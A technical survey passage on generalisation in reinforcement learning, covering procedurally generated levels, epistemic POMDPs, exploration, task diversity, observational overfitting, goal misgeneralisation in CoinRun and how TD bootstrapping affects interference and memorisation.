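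In Frogs, a road-crossing game, agents trained only on the hardest generated levels never learned to win. An adaptive method started with easy levels, then raised the difficulty slightly after each win and lowered it after each loss. Agents trained this way won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty, but none of the human-designed ones. One of those levels has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The researchers could not fully explain the failure on the other four. In Solarfox, by contrast, agents trained on generated levels also scored well on the human-designed ones.

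The kind of training level can matter more than the number of levels. In Zelda, a dungeon game, after 60 million steps, agents trained on four human-designed levels averaged 1.91 on the fifth, while the best agents trained on an endless supply of generated levels averaged 0.96. Random play scored 0.18. The comparison uses only one test level, and the maximum score on it is 8, so none of the agents did well.

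### What a finite set of levels leaves unknown

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a limited training set causes a problem that better feature learning alone cannot solve. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. But if it can read only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

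The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot has seen too few maps to be able to read every new one, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from it.

To state this formally, let D be the evidence from the training levels. Many possible environments M are consistent with D, and each has some probability P(M | D). If the agent's initial beliefs are well chosen, a policy's expected return at test time is

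$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\,[\,J_M(\pi)\,]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its return in environment M. The agent is in the same position as a player whose environment changes at random before each episode, without anyone saying which one it is. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

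The main example is a game in which the agent guesses which of ten categories a small picture of clothing belongs to. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent then guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 guesses in all. Suppose a trained agent assigns these probabilities to a new picture: shirt 0.81, coat 0.09, pullover 0.09 and dress 0.01.

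| What the agent does | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Says "shirt" every time | −3.8 |
| Says "shirt", then guesses at random among all ten categories | −1.7 |
| Guesses at random every time, with the best fixed probabilities | −1.5 |
| Works through the categories from most to least likely | −0.3 |

An agent that always answers "shirt" loses all 20 points in the 19% of cases where it is wrong. An agent that uses process of elimination loses 1 point if the picture shows a coat, 2 if it shows a pullover and 3 if it shows a dress, so its expected loss is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.3 points.

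An agent without memory cannot eliminate anything, because it does not know what it has already guessed. If it names category y with probability $\pi_y$ each time, and there is no limit on guesses, its expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{\pi_y} - 1\right)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that y is correct. This is smallest when $\pi_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. The square roots here are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6. The agent should therefore say "shirt" 56% of the time, "coat" and "pullover" 19% each, and "dress" 6%. It makes 1.6² − 1 = 1.56 mistakes on average, or about 1.5 with the limit of 20 guesses.

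On a familiar training picture, the agent is certain of the category, so all of these strategies name the right one at once and never need a second guess. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to learn what to do after a mistake. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures, it repeated its wrong answers on new pictures. It did worse on them than an agent that guessed randomly after its first mistake and one that used elimination, although all three did equally well in training.

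The best choice under uncertainty may even be an action that is never best in any one environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely and each has the same two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, the right lever does the reverse, and pulling neither gives 0. Either lever gives −0.5 on average, so an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in does better to pull neither, although an agent that knew would always pull the lever that gives 1.

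This reasoning may partly explain why added randomness helped in CoinRun, since an agent that varies its actions is less likely to keep repeating a mistake. But the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is. In a familiar maze it should go straight to the exit, while in a confusing one it may do better to wander. A fixed entropy bonus rewards randomness equally in both, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that it can fail badly. Retrying is also useless if the first mistake ends the episode, as it does in the corridor.

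LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. It clearly beat PPO on held-out levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's held-out return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline. Training several policies without the penalty also helped, but less.

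As an agent trains on more levels, fewer environments remain consistent with what it has seen, so the problem shrinks. The problem disappears if one policy is best in all the remaining environments, as in the corridor, where that policy is the obstacle rule.

### Exploration as a source of variety

An agent can also see more varied observations without any new levels. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a 5 by 5 grid. During training, the agent always starts in the same corner, and the goal is four moves away along the same edge. At test time, it starts in a different corner, eight moves from the goal. The agents used Q-learning with a table of values, so differences in how a neural network represents the grid could not affect the result.

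One agent usually took the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one, a common method called ε-greedy. The other added a bonus to each action's value:

$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. With c = 1, after 10,000 steps, an action tried once gets a bonus of 3.0, while one tried 100 times gets 0.3. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the ε-greedy agent often did badly because it had rarely visited that part of the grid. The agent with the bonus reliably found the best route.

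Jiang and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends on more than learning good features. *Explore-Go* (2024) partly disagrees, based on how the grid differs from Procgen. In the grid, the agent could have reached the test starting state during training, but in Procgen it can't visit the held-out levels. Exploration can help on those levels only if the network treats new situations as similar to ones it has explored. *Explore-Go* therefore attributes part of the benefit to an implicit form of feature learning.

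For larger games, Jiang and colleagues developed EDE, which trains several value estimates and explores where they differ. This is meant to separate uncertainty that more experience could reduce from uncertainty that would remain, such as not knowing which level the agent is in. On held-out Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the Q-learning method it builds on. Exploring based on both kinds of uncertainty together did much worse. But better exploration also speeds up training, so some of the improvement on held-out levels may not come from reduced memorisation.

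Exploration cannot fully replace new levels, because however widely an agent explores the red corridor, the pit stays where it is.

### More episodes or more kinds of task

Recent work has mostly studied how many different tasks an agent needs, where tasks may differ in goal as well as layout. *RynnValue* (2026) compared two ways of enlarging the training set for a model that predicts a robot's progress. With about the same total number of episodes, adding tasks kept reducing the error, while adding episodes of the same tasks soon stopped helping. *DIVE* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that use software tools. Increasing the data from 12,000 to 48,000 examples of one kind of task mainly improved performance on that kind, whereas more varied data brought larger gains on unfamiliar tasks. The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training also grew with variety.

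*Forge* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from training language models on optimisation problems, but its evidence is weaker because the difference it found is too small to show much. Models trained on 10 tasks scored 53.6 on unfamiliar problems, compared with 53.0 for models trained on 3 tasks with 3.3 times as much data per task.

The benefit of training on more tasks also depends on how the agent learns. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) further trained robot policies that could already attempt many tasks, using a limited selection of tasks. Performance on other tasks improved as the selection became larger and more varied, especially when the tasks called for different strategies. Methods that learned a value function to grade the robot's actions improved much more on new tasks than one that only imitated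 the robot's successful attempts.

In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that plans ahead generalised well from a limited set of tasks. An agent without planning generalised similarly well only when every training episode was a new task.

Even dozens of tasks may be too few if the new ones are very different. *Vintix* (2025) trained one model on 87 control tasks, aiming for it to learn new ones from its own recent attempts. The model improved through trial and error on some of them, but could not yet generally handle significantly new tasks.

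Too much variety can hinder an agent that has to keep learning. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid game called Banyan, in which agents combine objects to make a goal object. They could vary the layout, objects and recipe structure separately. When agents moved from one set of tasks to another, greater variety of any kind reduced the initial drop in performance. Varied recipe structures also reduced the harm that training on the new set did to performance on the old one.

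The researchers then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in succession. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per set, the success rate at the end of each set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, agents started each new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one, but then improved little and finished the tenth at 0.81. Their success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it. Seth and colleagues suggest that the agents kept getting better at what all the sets had in common, but became worse at learning what was specific to each new one. Neither larger networks nor several methods designed for continual learning removed the effect. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics game with randomly generated tasks.

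## When an agent relies on irrelevant parts of what it sees

The colour policy in the corridor game chose its actions by wall colour, which has nothing to do with where the pit is. Real game screens contain many such clues. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found some in Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the character runs and jumps towards the right. They trained agents on 47 levels, with rewards for horizontal progress, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and background textures.

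The researchers then hid everything except the scoreboard and timer, including the character, the enemies and the ground. The agent still reached a training reward of 5,000, the same threshold they had used for agents that saw the whole screen. The game is predictable enough that the timer indicates roughly where the character is, so the agent can learn what to press at each moment. On a new level, the character faces different obstacles at those times.

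Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for the three-layer network used on CoinRun, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA network. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real, but small compared with the gap between 1,250 and 5,000. The agents could still use the background, which slides backwards as the character moves forwards.

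### Splitting the observation in two

To study this problem separately, Song and colleagues kept the game fixed and changed only how it looks. Every level has the same underlying states, the same rewards, and the same response to each action. In state s of the level with seed θ, the agent receives the observation

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s),\, g_\theta(s))$$

The function f is the same on every level. In Sonic, it would produce the character, enemies and ground. The function $g_\theta$ changes between levels, like the background, and h combines their outputs into one observation. Both parts carry information about the state, so an agent can use either to choose good actions during training. Song and colleagues call reliance on g *observational overfitting*. An agent that ignores g earns the same return on every level, so any generalisation gap must come from the policy's response to g.

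### Why training on one level leaves the reliance in place

They first analysed a linear control problem, the linear quadratic regulator, in which the state changes linearly and the cost is a sum of squares. The best action is a fixed matrix times the state, $a = P_\star s$. The agent sees

$$o = \begin{bmatrix} W_c \\ W_\theta \end{bmatrix} s$$

where $W_c$ is the same on every level and $W_\theta$ is random for each level. Both matrices satisfy $W^\top W = I$, so either half of the observation is enough to recover the state. The policy is a matrix K, and the action is $a = Ko$.

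With a single training level, choose any number α and set

$$K_\alpha = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha P_\star W_c^\top & (1-\alpha) P_\star W_\theta^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

The action is then

$$K_\alpha o = \alpha P_\star W_c^\top W_c\, s + (1-\alpha) P_\star W_\theta^\top W_\theta\, s = P_\star s$$

which is optimal whatever α is. At α = 1 the policy uses only the shared part, and at α = 0 it uses only the level-specific part. A new level replaces the last $W_\theta$ with a different random matrix, so the second term no longer gives the right action. Only the policy with α = 1 works on every level.

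The smallest possible example shows why gradient descent does not find that policy. Let the state be a single number s, and let the agent try to cancel it, so that the next state is s + a and the cost is half its square. The observation is the pair (s, θs), where θ is 1 on some levels and −1 on others. The policy has two weights: $a = k_f s + k_g \theta s$. On a training level with θ = 1, if s² averages 1, the expected cost is

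$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + k_f + k_g)^2$$

Any two weights that add up to −1 are perfect in training. The slope of the cost is $1 + k_f + k_g$ for both weights, so each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. If both start at 0, both end at −½. On a new level with θ = −1, the two halves of the action then cancel, so the agent does nothing. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.5, they end at −0.1 and −0.9. The agent is still perfect in training, but on the new level its action is 0.8s, which pushes the state further from zero.

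The same thing happens in higher dimensions. Write W for the two matrices stacked together, n for the number of state variables, and p for the number of level-specific inputs. In the one-step problem, the gradient is

$$\nabla C = (I + KW)\,W^\top$$

Each row of K has n + p entries, but each row of this gradient is a combination of the n rows of $W^\top$, so gradient descent never changes the part of K outside their span. Relying on g does not hurt performance on the training level, so no gradient removes that reliance.

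Training on more levels brings the policy's weight on f closer to the correct value, because weight on f reduces the cost on every level, while weight on one level's g reduces it only on that level. Song and colleagues solved the one-step problem for m levels whose g parts are at right angles to one another. If the weights start at zero, the policy ends up with m/(m + 1) of the correct weight on f, which is half with one level and ten elevenths with ten.

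Random starting weights are harder to remove. With 10 state variables, 1,000 irrelevant inputs and starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an extra cost on new levels of about 75 after training on one level, 50 after ten and 1 after a hundred. A policy that does nothing has a cost of 5. Networks usually start with much smaller weights, so this example exaggerates the effect. A slight penalty on large weights would remove what is left of the random starting weights, but in the two-weight example it would still lead to −½ and −½.

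In the full multi-step problem, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding more linear layers to the policy narrowed the gap, even though the extra layers do not let the policy represent anything new, since a product of matrices is itself a matrix. Instead, they change which of the equally good solutions gradient descent reaches, an effect known as *implicit regularisation*. Wider or deeper networks also often generalised better on simulated control tasks with 10 training levels, though this depended on the task and the type of hidden unit.

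### Showing only the irrelevant part

To test convolutional networks, Song and colleagues turned the state into an 84-by-84-pixel image, half from f and half from g. They compared the three-layer network, the IMPALA network, and a larger IMPALA network with more *residual blocks* (groups of layers whose output is added to their input). The networks ranked in the same order on held-out levels as they had on CoinRun, with the larger IMPALA network best.

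The researchers then removed f and showed the agents only g. An agent could do well only by learning to read each level's images separately, which does not help on a new level. The table gives the results when the underlying task was linear control.

| Network | Weights quoted | Levels it could fit | Levels it could not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
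| Larger IMPALA | 823,000 | – | 2 |

Song and colleagues point out that the ranking for memorisation is the reverse of the ranking for generalisation. They take this as evidence of implicit regularisation, possibly from the residual blocks.

In the mazes with random rewards, by contrast, a larger convolutional network memorised more. However, the maze experiments used a single design at different sizes, while this test compares three different designs. The tasks also require memorising different things. A maze agent has to recognise the level and recall which of its five objects to collect, and filters that detect diamonds and walls are useful on every level. When the agent sees only g, each level turns the state into an image in its own way, so filters that decode one level may be useless on the next.

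The quoted network sizes are also doubtful. They match the standard designs for CoinRun's 64-by-64-pixel images. The same designs have about 1.7 million, 1.1 million and 0.9 million weights for 84-by-84 images, which reverses the order. Most of the three-layer network's weights are in a dense layer that grows with the image, while the larger IMPALA network shrinks the image much further before its dense layer. If the researchers used the standard designs, the network with the most weights memorised the most, as in the mazes.

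Even so, a twofold difference in size can hardly explain why one network fitted 30 levels and another failed to fit 2. The larger IMPALA network must have had enough capacity to fit two levels, but training did not find the weights to do so. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent will memorise. It counts a filter weight that applies across the whole image the same as a dense weight that applies at one position, and its ranking of the same designs can change with image size.

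Scores on CoinRun point the same way. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them originally built for image classification, on 100 levels. All of them scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but their scores on new levels varied widely:

| Held-out score | Networks |
|---|---|
| 6.5 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
| 6.0 | Inception-v4, ShakeShake |
| 5.5 | Larger IMPALA with batch normalisation, MobileNet-v1, MobileNet-v2, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 |
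| 5.0 | ResNet-101 |
| 4.0–4.5 | Two NASNet models |
| 3.0 | AlexNet, CifarNet, VGG-A, VGG-16 |
| 2.5 | Relational Memory Core, an attention-based network |

Training scores and network size were almost no help in predicting these differences. The standard VGG-16 has more than 30 times as many weights as MobileNet-v1, a network designed for phones, but it scored much lower. Its score of 3.0 means it collected the coin on about 30% of new levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with a blank screen, and it collected the coin on about half of new levels in a harder version of the game. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but a network that responds wrongly to what is on screen may well do worse than one that gets no visual input.

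### Running right instead of reaching the coin

Training on more levels reduces an agent's reliance on g because g changes from level to level. It cannot reduce reliance on a misleading feature that is the same on every level, because such a feature belongs to f in Song's construction. The coin's position in CoinRun is an example, since the coin is always at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the ordinary game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent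 gets stuck or dies.

The agent has learned a rule that works on any number of new levels, as long as the coin is at the far right, so this is not memorisation. Its generalisation gap on ordinary held-out levels can be close to zero. Something similar would happen in the corridor game if the generator put a flag just before every pit. An agent that jumped whenever it reached a flag would pass every held-out test but would fall into a pit that had no flag before it.

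The score can hide the problem even after the coin has moved. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the coin on 59.13% of levels where it had been moved. A scripted policy that cycled through three rightward moves collected it on 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's value estimate was high near the end of a level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the value estimate peaked just before it. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different wrong rules, roughly "keep going right" and "be at the wall". Neither test shows whether the network failed to detect the coin or detected it and gave it no weight. A later section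 covers ways to separate errors of perception from errors of choice.

Placing the coin at random on just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) got a similar result by placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level; the agent then reached coins anywhere in new levels. Mazes needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top-right corner, it learned to go to the corner. It kept relying partly on location until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

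### Which feature the agent relies on

When two features predict reward equally well, the network design and learning rule determine which one the agent follows, and the result is hard to predict. In one of the Langosco mazes, the goal was a yellow line. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained some of them on a second goal, and finally offered the agents pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs, with one score per object, correctly predicted which object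 an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Each agent had only one training run, but the pattern held across many combinations of goals.

The preferences an agent learned for its first goal also persisted after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent learned less about the second goal. The reason is similar to that in the linear control problem. In Brown and Young's mathematical model of these preferences, training raises the value of the current goal until it is high enough, and then stops. If redness already supplies most of that value, training adds little value to the new shape, and it does not remove old preferences that do not affect the reward. But a version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the effect of order was fairly small.

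### Evidence from more recent agents

Atari agents also learn rules that hold only in their training game. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height predicts the ball's height well. Blüml and colleagues describe agents that rely on the paddle in this way and play worse when it is hidden or stops moving. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be following the ball. Song's experiment with only the scoreboard visible is therefore stronger evidence than the saliency maps that suggested it. Agents given a list of objects instead of pixels were insensitive to colour changes, but they still did much worse after most changes to the gameplay.

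Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, tested appearance alone, using a platform game whose physics and rewards stay the same. Changing the background cut the average success rate from 0.90 to 0.42. A script that always runs right and jumps reaches 0.59, though with a far lower return. The result depended heavily on how varied the training backgrounds were:

| Training background | Test background | Relative fall in success rate |
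|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple, lime and indigo | 98.9% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 18.8% |
| One image | Another image | 9.6% |
| Three images | Another image | None |

Training on black probably never corrected the network's arbitrary response to other colours, an effect similar to that of the random starting weights in the linear problem. The first agent cannot have been using the background as a clue, because plain black contains no information about what to do. The test also favoured the agents by using the best success rate each one reached at any point in training.

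Agents that receive numbers instead of images have the same weakness. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pole-balancing agent received the usual four measurements plus eight irrelevant ones that correlated with the best action during training. It learned to rely on the irrelevant ones and failed when they turned into noise. An agent that saw only the four real measurements avoided the problem, but its designer had to know in advance which measurements were relevant.

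This kind of failure can also occur in agents trained without reward. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf, either sideways or upwards. In the demonstrations, sideways pulls usually came with a white background. The robot then often pulled sideways when the background was white, even with another book stacked on top, and succeeded only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

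Language models trained with reinforcement learning can also learn to rely on irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, which web search helps to answer, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it could run code. Every factual question carried a meaningless label that mentioned a web index. After training, adding the label to school mathematics problems raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed the problem.

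Labels that suggested code had no such effect when added to the mathematics problems. During training, the model improved a lot on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. They ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

As with the coin, exceptions in the training data weakened the false rule, but many more were needed. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, still raised unnecessary searches on the harder mathematics problems by 11.7 percentage points when 20% of the training questions with the cue were not factual. At 30%, the effect disappeared. One likely reason is that a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward, while a model that searches unnecessarily can still answer correctly and lose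 nothing. When the researchers deducted half a point for each search or code run that a second model judged unnecessary, the extra searches almost disappeared.

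## How learning values by bootstrapping pushes a network towards memorising

Whether an agent memorises also depends on its learning rule. Most of the agents described so far combined two rules. A policy gradient trained the *actor*, which chooses the actions, while a *critic* learned to predict returns. Researchers suspect that training the critic encourages memorisation, for two reasons. First, bootstrapped targets, which include the network's own estimate for the next state, exaggerate the differences between states early in training, and this may lead the network to treat each state separately. Second, accurate values can depend on which level the agent is in, even when the best action does not.

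### Learning the differences before the totals

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a table of values with one entry per state, so that no network is involved yet. If the policy is fixed and every entry moves towards its TD target in very small steps, the table V changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = R + \gamma P V - V$$

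Here R lists the expected reward in each state, and P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to every other. The first two terms are the target. At the true values, $V^\pi$, target and estimate are equal, so $R = V^\pi - \gamma P V^\pi$. Substituting this gives the rate at which the error changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(V - V^\pi) = -(I - \gamma P)(V - V^\pi)$$

Some patterns of error keep their shape when P averages them over the next state, and only change in size, by a factor λ (the pattern's *eigenvalue*). In a pattern with λ near 1, each state's entry is close to the average entry of the states that follow it, so the pattern is smooth. A pattern with λ = −1 changes sign at every step. TD learning shrinks each pattern of error by its own factor,

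$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$$

which falls faster for sharp patterns than for smooth ones. *Monte Carlo* learning uses the actual return as its target instead of bootstrapping, and shrinks every pattern by the same factor, $e^{-t}$.

The smallest example has two states. An agent alternates for ever between A and B and earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves A. With γ = 0.99, state A is worth 50.25 and state B 49.75. The smooth pattern adds the same amount to both states, and an error of this kind decays at a rate of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The alternating pattern adds to one state what it takes from the other, and its error decays at a rate of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, which is 199 times faster. If all estimates start at 0, they develop as follows:

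| Time | A, TD | B, TD | A, Monte Carlo | B, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 31.76 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 5.01 | 4.51 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| 100 | 31.86 | 31.35 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| 500 | 49.91 | 49.41 | 50.25 | 49.75 |

At time 1, TD learning has learned most of the half-point difference between the states but almost none of the 50 points they have in common. It therefore estimates state A's value at two and a half times B's, when the true value is only 1% higher. The difference appears in the immediate reward, whereas the large shared value builds up over many rounds of bootstrapping. The squared TD error has the same bias because it weights each pattern's squared error by $(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, so an error of 1 in the alternating pattern counts as much as an error of 199 in the smooth one.

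The derivation does not strictly cover the corridor game, where the agent never returns to a square, but the early values there have the same fault. After the first successful run with α = 0.5, square 9 has a value of 0.5 and square 8 has a value of 0. Their true values are 1 and 0.9.

"Smooth" here means that the value changes little from one moment to the next. When a character walks through a door into a new part of a game, the screen changes completely but the value hardly does. Lyle and colleagues expect smoothness over time and smoothness over appearance to agree in most games. They also note that true value functions are usually smooth with some sharp jumps, so a network eventually has to learn a few sharp differences.

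### From sharp targets to separate states

When a network updates its prediction for one state, its predictions for other states also change. Researchers call this *interference*, whether it helps or harms. In the two-state calculation, suppose a share k of every update at A carries over to B, and vice versa. The smooth error then decays at a rate of 0.01(1 + k) and the alternating error at 1.99(1 − k). With k = 0.9, the alternating error decays only about ten times faster than the smooth one. With k = 0.99, both decay at 0.0199, so a network that spreads its updates widely enough can cancel the effect.

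Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for linear models with fixed features. In their theory, the order in which patterns are learned by TD depends on the features as well as on the transitions between states, so we cannot predict what a network will learn first from the result for tables alone. Their theory leaves out how features change during training, which matters most for memorisation.

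Early targets give even a network that strongly prefers smooth functions little smooth information to learn from. Lyle and colleagues tested this on random walks through randomly generated graphs, using a model that could represent only smooth patterns. Training the model on the true values of more states improved its predictions for the remaining states, but adding states did not help when the targets contained only sharp patterns. Targets based on just a few steps of reward had much the same weakness.

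This harm can persist after the network's targets improve. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks first on rapidly oscillating functions and then on an ordinary value function. These networks made poor predictions for states between the ones they had trained on.

The theory is weakest in its last step, which links sharp targets to weak interference. Lyle and colleagues show that steps of finite size act like a mild penalty on steep gradients. They argue that a network under this penalty can fit sharp differences more safely if an update for one state barely changes its predictions for others. But Lyle, who revisits the work in the doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), concedes that the effect is hard to analyse exactly in deep networks and supports it with experiments instead.

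### Measuring how far an update spreads

To measure interference, Lyle and colleagues take a sample of transitions from the agent's experience and make a trial update on each one separately. If $\theta$ are the current weights and $\theta_i$ the weights after a step on transition i, the *update matrix* records the change this step makes at every sampled state j:

$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j)$$

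(The paper's formula has $x_i$ in both places, but the appendix's version for policies has the right indices.) In a lookup table, an update changes only its own entry, so all the non-zero numbers lie on the diagonal. If the value function depended on a single weight, all the rows would be multiples of one another.

The *update rank* is the number of singular values of this matrix that exceed one tenth of the largest, where singular values measure the strength of the matrix's independent directions. Suppose an update at either of two states raises that state's value by 0.5. If it leaves the other state's value unchanged, the singular values are 0.5 and 0.5, and the update rank is 2. If it also raises the other state's value by 0.45, the singular values are 0.95 and 0.05, and the update rank is 1. A high update rank therefore means that the network updates the values of different states mostly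 independently, as a lookup table would.

Deep Q-networks on Atari games began with a low update rank. In games with frequent rewards, the rank rose significantly within 5 million frames, ending above that of a randomly initialised network, and the update matrices came to resemble those of tables. Networks that received no reward kept a low update rank, which fits the theory because the targets contain no sharp differences without rewards. But a low update rank is not always a good sign, since a network that can no longer tell states apart (the feature collapse described in the next section) would also have one.

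### Bootstrapping compared with ordinary regression

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured interference differently. If f is the network's output, the interference between inputs u and v is

$$\bar\rho_{u,v} = \nabla_\theta f(u)^\top \nabla_\theta f(v)$$

If the number is positive, a small step that raises the output for u also raises it for v. The researchers trained agents on a version of the hidden-digit game that used photographs. They compared Q-learning agents, policy-gradient agents and ordinary image classifiers with the same network designs.

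Given enough training pictures, Q-learning agents with lower interference tended to have a larger generalisation gap. Among the classifiers, lower interference went with a smaller gap. The policy-gradient agents mostly showed no strong relationship. Bootstrapping may not explain the whole difference between the Q-learning agents and the classifiers, because part of it could come from predicting numbers instead of classes. When Bengio and colleagues pooled their runs, networks trained by ordinary regression to predict numbers such as house prices resembled the Q-learning agents, with a weak negative correlation between interference and the gap.

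Their Atari experiments separate the two better, because the data stay the same. They recorded games played by a trained agent, then trained new networks on the recordings, either by Q-learning or by regression on the trained agent's own values. After an update for one moment of play, they checked whether predictions had improved for moments up to 30 steps before and after. Predictions improved under regression, especially within about 10 steps. The improvement under Q-learning was less than a tenth as large and faded over fewer steps.

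The researchers also varied the amount of bootstrapping. They used TD(λ), a version of TD learning that uses longer stretches of actual reward, and so bootstraps less, as its setting λ rises from 0 to 1 (this λ is unrelated to the eigenvalues above). In Ms. Pac-Man, the gradients at neighbouring moments were more alike when λ was closer to 1. This is the most direct evidence that bootstrapping weakens interference, but it comes from training data and does not show how the networks would perform on new levels.

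Bengio and colleagues suggest that the signs of the errors are partly responsible. Suppose there are no rewards and no discounting, and six successive states have estimated values of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Every estimate except the last is 1 below its target, so an update that raises several neighbours together helps them all. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 instead, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign. An update that spreads to neighbouring states then reduces about half of the errors and increases the rest.

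### Why weak interference can be useful

Spreading updates widely can also make TD learning unstable. Suppose a single weight w gives state A a value of w and the next state, B, a value of 2w. There are no rewards, so both values should be 0, but the agent only ever updates A. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the target for A is 1.98. The update raises w, which also raises the target, and the estimates grow without limit. If the values were stored in a table, updating A would not change B's value, and the estimate for A would settle.

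Lyle and colleagues showed the same problem on a ring of 50 states, where one state had a reward and only 40 were updated. They used a kernel method, in which the designer chooses how far each update spreads to other states. With γ = 0.99 and a wide spread, the estimates diverged under TD learning but not under Monte Carlo learning. With a very narrow spread, the method fitted the training states easily but predicted zero for the other states.

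In Bengio and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man experiments, deep Q-networks with both high interference and frequent changes in the sign of the error scored much worse than the others. Much smaller learning rates reduced the problem but required many more updates. Weak interference may therefore help an agent to learn its training game at all, so increasing interference just to improve generalisation is risky.

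### Values that depend on the level

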